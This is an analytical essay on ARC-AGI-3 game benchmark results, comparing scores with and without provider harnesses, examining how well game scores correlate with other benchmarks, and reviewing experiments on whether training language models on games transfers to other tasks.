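
| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard setup | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
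| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The adapter lets the agent remember what it has done. With it, Astra scored higher at the "none" reasoning setting than it did at maximum reasoning in the standard setup, and it cost less.

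Oddly, the model scored 35.2% with no reasoning in the standard setup, twice its score with low reasoning. One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the standard setup keeps, while at low effort it thinks in private and the setup discards that reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't offer this explanation, and its table doesn't separate the effect of keeping the reasoning from the effect of compaction.

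Press coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's figure came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard setup. She admitted that her own outlet, The Next Web, had made the same comparison. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%.

Constantin's headline goes too far in the other direction, though. OpenAI gave Sol the same two features, but Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the ones where Astra scored 99.9%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Memory lets a strong model use its abilities, but it didn't bring Sol close to Astra's score.

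Other companies' models also have two scores now. These are the main results on the semi-private games:

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch in March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

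The figures for Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the results ARC Prize released on December 4. In November, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave a figure of 79% for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 leads the standard setup with either figure.

OpenAI's model has the highest score anyone has achieved, but Anthropic's leads in the standard setup. This may not be a true reversal, because Faisal gives no adapter score for Fable 5.2, which might also reach 100%. The three models with both scores rank in the same order either way, but the gap between them shrinks from 20.5 points in the standard setup to 2.5 with the adapter. A buyer can learn very little about how models rank from the adapter scores, since all of them are close to 100%.

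Comparing scores from different sets of games causes a similar problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol played the public games and Opus 5 played the semi-private ones. In the standard setup, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the adapter features helped in the same proportion on both sets, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5's score. This estimate is crude, but it is more informative than the raw comparison.

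### Harnesses that people built for the games

The provider adapter contains nothing about ARC-AGI-3, whereas the designers of Schema and OPINE-World knew what kind of game the model would face. Courtis and colleagues list GPT-5.5's scores as 0.5% alone, 22.2% to 63.7% with four other harnesses, and 84.3% with their own. When scores vary this much with the same model, the benchmark largely measures how well the harness was designed.

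Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested the harnesses on all 25 public games, most of which the researchers had not seen. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one harness, called Duke, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but the model scored 0% on bp35 with or without the harness.

The paper concludes that success on games the researchers had seen does not carry over to games they had not. Its example doesn't support this very well. The harness worked on tr87 and failed on bp35, but neither was among the three games the researchers worked from, so it did carry over to one new game. Also, only two of fourteen human testers finished bp35. A fairer conclusion is that a handcrafted harness helps a lot on some new games and not at all on others, and that its average score is a poor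 guide to how it will do on another new game, let alone in a job.

NVIDIA's AVO is a better candidate for a general harness. NVIDIA presented AVO as raising Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100%. The 100% was measured on the 25 public games, but the 30% matches Opus 5's official score, which was measured on the harder semi-private games. If NVIDIA used that official score as its baseline, the comparison exaggerates how much AVO added.

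AVO had already sped up programs for graphics chips, which is work somebody would pay for, so it is one example of a system that is good at both games and paid work. But the most important similarity between chip programs and the games is that an agent can test its attempts repeatedly. It can run each version of a chip program, check that the output is correct and time it, as often as needed. AVO's success at both is therefore good evidence about work that can be tested this way, but weak evidence about the rest of the economy.

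### Small systems in the 2026 competition

Entries in ARC Prize's annual competition run offline on limited hardware and can't use Astra or Claude. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* lists a $700,000 prize for a score of 100%, which nobody has claimed. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56%.

Tufa Labs had also won the contest's midyear prize, with a system called The Duck. It used Qwen 3.6, an open model that is small by current standards, with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The Duck treats a game as a programming problem: it gets the screen as data in a live Python session, runs code to examine it, makes a move and looks at the result. When its memory fills up, it drops the oldest messages. According to ARC Prize, the team found that its handcrafted tools made the model worse, and that most of the gains came from better base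 models and from letting the model see images of the board. The third-place entry got its best score with all of its extra components switched off.

Other competitors found structure more useful. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes compressing a larger open model, with 176 billion parameters, to run for nine hours on a single graphics card. Its agents save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, so they don't lose what they have learned when the model's memory fills up. The system scored 75.56% on the leaderboard that competitors could see during the contest. Frieder credits the combination of many design and training choices rather than any single one.

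These scores are about as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the standard setup, but the games and conditions differ, so we can't say that the small systems play better. I would be very surprised if a compressed open model on one graphics card were as useful in an office as OpenAI's best model. I think this is a serious problem for the view that high scores predict useful agents. Once people have prepared a system for these games, a score in the seventies is only weak evidence of what else it can do.

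### Which score should predict usefulness

ARC Prize originally wanted its official leaderboard to score only the model, without a harness. It reasoned that a harness contains the intelligence of the people who designed it, and that a truly general system wouldn't need their help with each new task. The small competition systems support this argument. A common interface also lets a buyer compare companies on equal terms.

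There is also a more practical argument for the standard setup. Long jobs eventually exceed any agent's memory, and the agent then has to depend on the notes it chose to write. An agent that keeps good notes in the standard setup might do better on a three-week project than one that relies on its provider to store everything. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test.

OpenAI argues for scoring the whole system because nobody uses the bare model. It trains its models to keep their reasoning, and ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex both do so. A test that discards this reasoning measures a product OpenAI doesn't sell. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that better harnesses are economically valuable and expects the best general ideas to end up inside the models. Step-by-step reasoning began as an outside technique for GPT-3 and was later built into OpenAI's o1, and next year's models will probably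 include some of today's harnesses too.

The two sides now disagree less. In July, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet said that harnesses made for the benchmark were not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair, as long as ARC Prize reported the settings and the cost. He conceded that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies. Since September, ARC Prize has published both scores.

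Chollet's distinction also seems right for predicting usefulness. A score is better evidence about a product if the model ran with the memory and tools that customers get than if it ran with tools designed for grid games. By that standard, the adapter scores count as evidence of usefulness, AVO's mostly does, and the scores of Schema, OPINE-World and the competition entries don't.

However, not every customer gets the provider's harness. OpenAI ended its July article by urging developers to switch from its older interface to the one that retains reasoning, which suggests that some were still running its models in something like the standard setup. For a company that had connected a model to its own software this way, 62.7% may have been the more relevant number.

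## Whether models that do well on games do well on other tests

The ranking reading holds only if the models that do best on games also tend to do best on other tasks. Researchers have studied this for AI benchmarks in general by checking whether different tests rank models in the same order, and a few of these studies include games.

### Comparing two rankings

Suppose five imaginary models take a game test and a coding test:

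| Model | Game score | Game rank | Coding score | Coding rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 61 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 40 | 2 | 70 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 55 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 35 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two tests rank the models identically, −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when the orders have nothing to do with each other. For $n$ models without ties, where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks,

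$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

The size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect the result, so Model A could have scored 41 on the games without changing it. This is useful because a ten-point gain may be easy on one benchmark and very hard on another.

A correlation of 0.8 is high, and in eight of the ten possible pairs, the same model scores higher on both tests. But a buyer who picked the best game player to write code would get the second-best coder. The correlation could also be luck, since two unrelated tests of five models would correlate at 0.8 or higher about one time in 15.

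### Most benchmarks roughly agree

Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks, chosen so that every pair had at least five models in common. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for two in different categories, such as math and coding. (One passage on Epoch AI's page swaps these figures, but the page's summary and Epoch AI's newsletter both give them in this order.) A correlation based on only five models could be far off, but the median of 105 pairs is much harder to explain by chance. A model's rank on one test therefore predicts its rank on a different kind of test almost as well as its rank on another test of the same kind.

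Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index on this agreement. The index gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$, so that

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI chooses the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores, which lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks, but this is partly circular because the index is calculated from those benchmarks.

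The index assumes that one scale is enough. Principal component analysis can show how much of the variation between models one scale captures. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on.

The first component in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* captures about half of the variation in benchmark scores, and its weights are all positive and fairly similar. BALROG, the game suite that includes NetHack, has a weight of 0.27, the same as two question-and-answer tests. This is fairly direct evidence that game scores partly reflect whatever makes models do well on exams.

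The method needs a score for every model on every test, but most models haven't taken most tests. Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar models, which probably makes the benchmarks look more alike than they are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. The paper treats this as a weakness of current testing, since ten tests that mostly measure the same thing aren't much more informative than two or three.

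Epoch AI's second component is borderline significant. It gives positive weight to simulated office jobs and operating a computer, and negative weight to understanding video and very hard math. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all Claude models, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

A second game benchmark, the Factorio Learning Environment, has a high weight (0.33) in this component. It groups with the work-like tests even after the analysis removes general capability, so this kind of game might measure something about work that exams miss. But agents play Factorio by writing programs, and Anthropic has put a lot of effort into making Claude good at coding. BALROG, also a game benchmark, isn't among the benchmarks with the largest weights. The connection between Factorio and office tasks may therefore come from coding rather than from playing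 games.

The article also describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look about the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, where teaching a model to play games would not make it better at spreadsheets, but both scores would still rise together when a company worked on both.

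### How much of the agreement comes from time

New models are better than old ones at almost everything. Epoch AI warns that this inflates its correlations, especially for benchmarks with results from many years. One of its benchmarks, METR Time Horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Progress over shorter periods matters too. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and only 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5.

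Partial correlation is a way to adjust for this. It measures how far two tests still agree after we subtract from each score what the release date alone would predict. If $G$ is the game score, $W$ the score on another test and $T$ the release date, then

$$r_{GW \cdot T} = \frac{r_{GW} - r_{GT}\,r_{WT}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{GT}^2)(1 - r_{WT}^2)}}$$

Suppose the two tests correlate at 0.85 and each correlates with release date at 0.9. The partial correlation, controlling for release date, is (0.85 − 0.81)/0.19, or about 0.21. The 0.85 correlation would then be little help in predicting which of two models released in the same month is better. The result is sensitive to the inputs, though. If each test correlated with release date at 0.8 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.58.

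The effect seems milder in real data, at least for exams. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) removed the time trend from 19 models' scores on five tests of knowledge, math, science and coding. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between tests was still 0.71. The paper compares this with 0.82 before the adjustment, but that figure seems to come from a different set of tests. For these five, a 90% share implies an average correlation of about 0.87 before the adjustment, so time accounted for more of the agreement than the paper's comparison suggests.

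Krakauer also argues that models are specializing in ways the common factor doesn't capture. After he subtracted the factor, seven of the ten pairs of tests correlated negatively, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction alone would produce roughly this result. Subtracting a model's average from its five scores leaves remainders that add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With five similar tests, the average correlation between the remainders would be about −0.25 even if no model specialized in anything.

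The agreement that remains after adjusting for release date may largely reflect model size. A big model and a small one released on the same day will differ on most tests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the dominant factor in a large set of open models' scores appeared to stand in for parameter count. Modeling size separately removed that factor.

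The correlations still have some use, since newer and larger models are usually better workers, but people can predict that without a benchmark. Choosing between large models released within a few months of each other is harder, and the published correlations probably overstate how much game scores help with that choice.

### Six games and twenty benchmarks

*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) more directly compares how eight models, including GPT-4o and o3, do on six games with how they do on 20 benchmarks in areas such as math, coding and language. The games are Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush, Super Mario Bros. and the courtroom drama Ace Attorney.

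The rank correlations make intuitive sense. Sokoban correlates with math and coding, Candy Crush with coding, and Ace Attorney with language. Game rankings predicted from the models' scores in language, physics, vision, math and coding correlated with the actual rankings at 0.93 for Sokoban and between 0.82 and 0.87 for Tetris, Ace Attorney and Candy Crush. The correlation was only 0.30 for Super Mario Bros. and 0.25 for 2048.

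The correlation for Sokoban is very weak evidence, because the formula fits six adjustable numbers (five weights and a constant) to only eight models. An ordinary fit of this size to random numbers has an average $r^2$ of 5/7 (a correlation of about 0.85), and its correlation reaches 0.93 or more about 30% of the time. None of the published weights is negative, so the researchers probably ruled out negative weights, which would make a high correlation by luck less likely. A proper test would predict the results of models left out of the fit, but with only eight models, few can be left out.

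The raw scores suggest a simpler explanation. Five of the eight models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. With the benchmark's harness on, all five scored above zero on Sokoban and the other three scored zero. Any test that favors reasoning models would therefore match the Sokoban results fairly well. The same five also beat the other three at 2048, so a reasonable predictor should have worked there too, and the 0.25 may reflect the formula more than the game.

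Memorization can also make game scores correlate with other test scores. In Ace Attorney, models whose answers resembled transcripts that fans had posted online tended to score higher. This pattern disappeared once the researchers masked names, paraphrased the text and made the models reason explicitly. Before those changes, scores on the game and on a language exam could have correlated partly because remembering a lot of text from the internet helped models on both.

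### Tests that disagree

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found far less agreement between exams and agent tasks. The paper used published results for about a dozen models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The exams covered general knowledge, math and short coding problems. The agent tasks were fixing bugs in real software, using a command line and serving customers. Most of the correlations between exam and agent scores were negative. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a widely used knowledge exam, differed by as much as 30 points at fixing bugs.

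These results don't show that models that do worse on exams make better agents. The exam scores came from base models, before their developers trained them to follow instructions, while the agent scores came from the finished versions. Much of a model's skill as an agent may come from that later training. Most of the scores on the knowledge and math exams also fell between 80 and 90, so small differences could change the models' ranking. Epoch AI's sample includes models with a much wider range of ability, which could explain much of the difference between the two results.

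Qin and colleagues then wrote their own questions from records of successful agent work. For example, a model might see the first part of a bug fix and have to choose the next step. Scores on these questions correlated strongly with performance on bug fixing, although the comparison used even fewer models.

This result weakens the argument that games predict useful work because they are interactive. The questions in *APTBench* are not interactive, since the model only picks an option or completes a line of text. They do share the job's content, which ARC-AGI-3 excludes by design. A game might still predict performance across many jobs better than questions about bug fixing would, but nobody has shown that it does.

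A single scale also cannot account for how people compare with AI models. Most people do very well on the original ARC-AGI puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. In 2026, researchers therefore extended Epoch AI's index to four skills and included groups of people among the test-takers. The weight on each skill differs by benchmark, and strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another.

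| Skill | Tests that define it best |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks and a visual physics test |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science questions and research-level math |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks and freelance projects |
| Older question answering | Exams that leading models no longer take |

According to Epoch AI, agents in GBAEval, one of the agentic tests, have to build a Game Boy Advance emulator, a program that imitates the old console, and aren't graded on how well they play. GBAEval is therefore not a game benchmark, despite its name.

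ARC Prize's earlier puzzles and work-like tasks ended up on different scales, which is evidence against treating a score on abstract puzzles as a measure of agentic skill. The four-skill version also predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did, so the extra scales are probably not just noise.

Still, the same model can score high on both skills. In late August 2026, the analysis placed the best models at about the level of a skilled generalist on both fluid intelligence and agentic capabilities. The two scales are also distinct partly because the analysis includes people, whose results differ greatly from AI's. A buyer comparing only AI models may find the scales less distinct.

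The scales also depend on many assumptions, because only 6% of the possible scores exist. Without assumptions about how groups of people compare and how model families improve, repeated runs produced two different sets of skills. Even in the final version, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on agentic capabilities.

### The missing study of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 may not belong in the same group as the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% on the first and 69% on the second, but 0.5% on the third. None of the studies above reports how ARC-AGI-3 scores correlate with anything else, and measuring those correlations would have been almost impossible for most of 2026.

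At first, the scores were too low to rank the models much better than at random. ARC Prize reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 on the semi-private games. Over 55 games, that difference equals about 14% of the points for a single game, which an agent could earn by matching the human baseline on the tutorial levels of two five-level games.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter are now too high to rank the leading models. The standard setup still separates them, but the main published results cover only seven models, so a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Improvement over time is also a bigger problem here than in Epoch AI's data. The best score in the standard setup rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in less than a year, so ARC-AGI-3 will correlate with almost any measure on which newer models do better.

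Epoch AI plots each model's score on Earthborne Rangers against the score its Capabilities Index predicts, to show which models play better or worse than their general capability implies. Researchers could usefully do the same for ARC-AGI-3, then check whether models that do better than predicted on games also do better than predicted on work tasks.

### What a common factor would be worth

If a strong common factor underlies scores on different tests, game scores should roughly indicate which models are better at other things. But so would any good benchmark, including a math exam, which would probably cost much less than the $18,817 spent on Astra's best run. An index of many tests should do better than either, since the peculiarities of individual tests partly cancel out.

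A common factor also wouldn't show whether any model is good enough to employ, since the best of ten models could still make too many mistakes to keep a company's books. And it wouldn't show that getting better at games makes a model better at anything else. Testing that takes training experiments such as the one in *LMGAME-BENCH*.

A game score deserves special attention only if it adds information that the other tests lack. We can measure this with the partial correlation formula by replacing release date with the general index. Suppose game scores and work performance correlate at 0.7, and each correlates with the index at 0.8. The partial correlation is then (0.7 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.17. Its square is about 0.03, so the game score would explain about 3% of the variation in work performance that the index leaves unexplained. If game scores and work performance correlated at 0.8 instead,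 the game score would explain about 20%.

Games that a developer has never seen could help reveal which models the index overestimates. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index overestimates some models because developers can optimize for well-known benchmarks, and there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. But the small systems in ARC Prize's competition show that developers can prepare for a type of game without seeing the actual games. A model that does much better on games than the index predicts might be a fast learner whose ability exams underestimate, or it might just be a specialist in games. We would have to give it some work to do to find out.

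## What training on games improves elsewhere

Game scores and other test scores can rise together because newer models are bigger, or because developers work on several skills at once. Researchers can rule out both explanations by testing one model on several tasks before and after training it on a game. If the model gets better at online shopping, the training must have taught it something that also helps with shopping. This effect is called transfer.

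The model may have learned something trivial, such as how to put its answers in the required format. A lack of transfer also wouldn't refute the ranking reading, which can be true even if games and work share no skills. The experiments below all use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes its more successful attempts more likely.

### From Sokoban to online shopping

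*LMGAME-BENCH* correlates game performance with exam performance, and it also reports training two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, one on Sokoban and the other on Tetris. Both games were very simple versions, with 6 by 6 boards and one box in Sokoban and a 4 by 4 board in Tetris.

| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6 by 6 | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
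| Tetris, one block type | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Block stacking, shown as a grid | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| Block stacking, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| School mathematics | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

WebShop is a simulated online store where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a request. Training on Sokoban raised the model's successes there from 18 to 49 out of 256, too large a change to be luck. The same training left its school mathematics scores about the same and made it worse at writing database queries. In block stacking, the model improved a lot when it saw the blocks as a grid but not at all when it read about them in sentences, which suggests that part of what it learned was how to read grids.

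Much of the WebShop gain, from 7.0 to 19.1, may have come from the model getting used to an awkward prompt. In the main experiment, the prompt told the model to write out its thoughts before each action. Without that instruction, the model scored 37.9 before Sokoban training, according to a table in the paper's appendix. Removing the instruction therefore raised the score by 31 points, while Sokoban training raised it by 12. Sokoban training still raised the score without the instruction, to between 41.8 and 43.8, but gains that small could be luck.

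### A household, a laboratory and a shop

In January 2026, researchers at Meta and several universities published a broader experiment. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one environment each, then tested every copy on the others. Besides WebShop and Sokoban, they used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and SciWorld, which simulates experiments in a laboratory. The original model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, so they first showed it expert demonstrations, along with its own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each copy completed:

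| Further training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Each copy of the model improved in the environment it was trained in and got worse in the other three. Liu and colleagues report that training on Sokoban carried over to SciWorld better than training on ALFWorld did, but both lowered the SciWorld score, Sokoban by 5 points and ALFWorld by 8. The smaller drop from Sokoban is surprising because ALFWorld and SciWorld involve similar actions, such as picking up and using objects, while Sokoban is an abstract puzzle. This suggests that a training environment's realism is a poor guide to how well the training carries over.

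Sokoban's advantage on SciWorld disappeared with longer training. Liu and colleagues also trained a copy of the model on Sokoban for twice as long, which brought its total gain on that game to 68.4 points, slightly more than the 60.6 points the ALFWorld-trained copy had gained on ALFWorld. Its SciWorld score fell to 9.7, just below the ALFWorld copy's 10.0. The Sokoban copy still had a higher average across all the other environments.

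### Two proposed causes

Liu and colleagues think that an environment does less damage if it gives the agent a lot of information to process and requires difficult planning. They measure information by the average number of characters in each state's description, and planning difficulty by the average number of steps per attempt, counting every failure as the maximum of 50. To compare the results, they rank the copies on each environment the copies had not trained on and add up each copy's ranks.

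| Training environment | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Sum of ranks (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

Four environments are too few to establish two causes. Only ALFWorld has short descriptions and only WebShop has short attempts, so each cause mostly explains one poor result, and any other peculiarity of that environment could explain it equally well. The measures are also crude. Sokoban's descriptions are long because Liu and colleagues listed the coordinates of the walls and other objects, after finding that the model learned little from a drawn board. The same puzzle would have seemed to contain much less information as a drawing. Liu and colleagues call their evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

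They did test the first cause directly. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details to the descriptions, such as the color of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page, and left the task itself unchanged. They tried this with three training environments and two starting versions of the model. In all six cases, the combined score on the other environments was higher than after ordinary training, by 6% to 33%. (The paper prints larger gains for three of the cases, but they don't match its own formula.)

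This is good evidence that distractions reduce forgetting, but weaker evidence about the role of information. An agent can ignore details such as the color of a wall, and the distractions may only have stopped the model from memorizing exact wording. For the version of the model in the table above, eight of the nine scores on other environments stayed below their starting values. Liu and colleagues did not run a similar test for planning difficulty.

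### One game, opposite effects

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (March 2026) reported more encouraging results. Xi, Guo and colleagues trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on one of five environments. Two were games: TextCraft, where the agent crafts Minecraft items, and BabyAI, a simple grid world. The other three were WebShop, ALFWorld and a question-answering task with a search engine. On average, the models gained 51 and 41 points in the environment they trained on, and a little over 3 points in the others.

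These results may differ from Liu and colleagues' because the models had different starting points. Liu and colleagues' Llama model had already been trained on three of the four environments, so new training could overwrite what it had learned. The models in the March study had less learning to overwrite and more room to improve. Leading commercial models have already been trained on many tasks, so their starting point may be closer to the Llama model's.

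Individual results also vary widely around the averages. Training on TextCraft raised the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 38.3 but slightly lowered the smaller model's. Training on BabyAI raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4 but cut the larger model's from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI listing the available actions at every step, so the agent learns to rely on a list that WebShop doesn't provide. That is plausible, but the smaller model trained with the same lists and its score nearly doubled. A result for one game and one model may therefore not hold for another.

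Training on search questions raised the larger model's score on WebShop, a shopping benchmark, to 47.1, more than training on either game did. The model learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Training on WebShop itself raised the score to 86.5.

Developers can also train one model on several environments in turn. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on WebShop and then on TextCraft, it scored 82.5 on TextCraft and its WebShop score barely fell. A company could make a model good at both games and office work by training it on both, even if training on one didn't help with the other. That result would match Epoch AI's "contingent" world.

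### A hundred games and real software

Larger sets of games might teach more general lessons. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 100 games drawn with text characters. They also trained separate copies on 100 math problems and on 100 coding problems. Comparing the copies shows whether games teach anything that math and coding practice doesn't.

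On Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning problems, the original model scored 56.0%. The copy trained on games scored 63.5%, compared with 62.3% for the copy trained on math and 59.0% for the copy trained on coding. The game-trained copy also improved on problems that weren't games. This is the best evidence so far that playing games can teach a small model general skills.

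However, the advantage over math training is fragile, since the math-trained copy did better when Creus Castanyer and colleagues allowed only short answers. Game training also reduced the share of answers that hit the length limit from 22.6% to 6.5%, so part of its gain may come from finishing more answers. But the math and coding copies also hit the limit less often than the original model, so finishing more answers doesn't fully explain why game training came out ahead.

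The gains did not extend to real software. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source programs, the original model fixed 48 of 500 and the game-trained copy fixed 36. On SWE-bench Pro, a similar test, the number rose from 46 to 51 out of 576. Neither change is statistically significant, but the results make a gain of more than about three percentage points unlikely on either test. Scores on competition mathematics also stayed flat.

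The closest comparison for a larger model used documents instead of games. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model to answer questions about documents stored as files on a virtual computer, which it had to explore. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 45.0% to 48.0%. Another copy, trained on the same kind of questions without a computer, reached 47.6%, fixing two fewer bugs. The interaction itself added almost nothing, at least for fixing software.

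In two experiments by Cheng and colleagues, training helped most when it resembled the task being tested. Training with a computer raised the score on reading long documents stored as files, a task much like the training, from 23.9% to 36.1%, while the copy trained without a computer got slightly worse. Training a 4-billion-parameter model directly on software tasks raised its SWE-bench Verified score from 11.2% to 17.4%, compared with 12.8% after training on the document questions.

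### What the experiments leave untested

The models trained on games had 3 to 8 billion parameters. A much larger model might learn more general skills from the same games, or it might gain nothing because it already has those skills. The games were text-based, and apart from the software tests, most of the work-like tasks were simulations. For example, Liu and colleagues' version of WebShop has 1,000 products and doesn't simulate customers changing their minds.

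A bigger problem with applying these results to ARC-AGI-3 is that the agents mostly received instructions on how to play. The Sokoban prompt in *LMGAME-BENCH* explains the goal, the moves and the meaning of every symbol. GlyphBench names the actions and provides a key to the symbols. These games give an agent practice in planning, but much less in discovering the rules and the goal. ARC-AGI-3 requires that discovery, which is the main reason to think it resembles a new job. A better experiment would train a large model on games with hidden rules, train a second copy for equally long on something else, and compare the two on professional tasks.

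### When a higher game score predicts less

Training can also raise a game score while making the model worse at other tasks. Liu and colleagues repeated their Sokoban experiment without letting the model reason step by step. Its gain on Sokoban rose from 35.7 to 60.7 points, but it scored 9.2 instead of 20.0 on ALFWorld and 7.8 instead of 13.0 on SciWorld. Choosing between the two versions by Sokoban score would therefore have selected the one that did worse on the other two benchmarks. Liu and colleagues suspect that models trained without step-by-step reasoning learn shortcuts that work only in the training environment.

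A developer can produce a similar effect on a benchmark with hidden test questions. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could work for ARC Prize's earlier puzzles. A model invents similar puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of puzzles, a hidden test puzzle is likely to resemble one the model has practiced.

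ARC Prize believes that leading models have been trained on ARC material. Its published evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's color numbering without being prompted. Models receive the earlier puzzles as grids of numbers, which ARC Prize displays to people as colors, and Gemini correctly matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta. It could hardly have guessed that code, so its training data almost certainly included ARC material.

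ARC's puzzles have been public since 2019, and a model could learn their color code from a few web pages without practicing a single puzzle. Knowing the code therefore doesn't show how much training on ARC material helped the model. Comparing the model's scores on ARC puzzles with its scores on equally hard puzzles in an unfamiliar format would be more informative.

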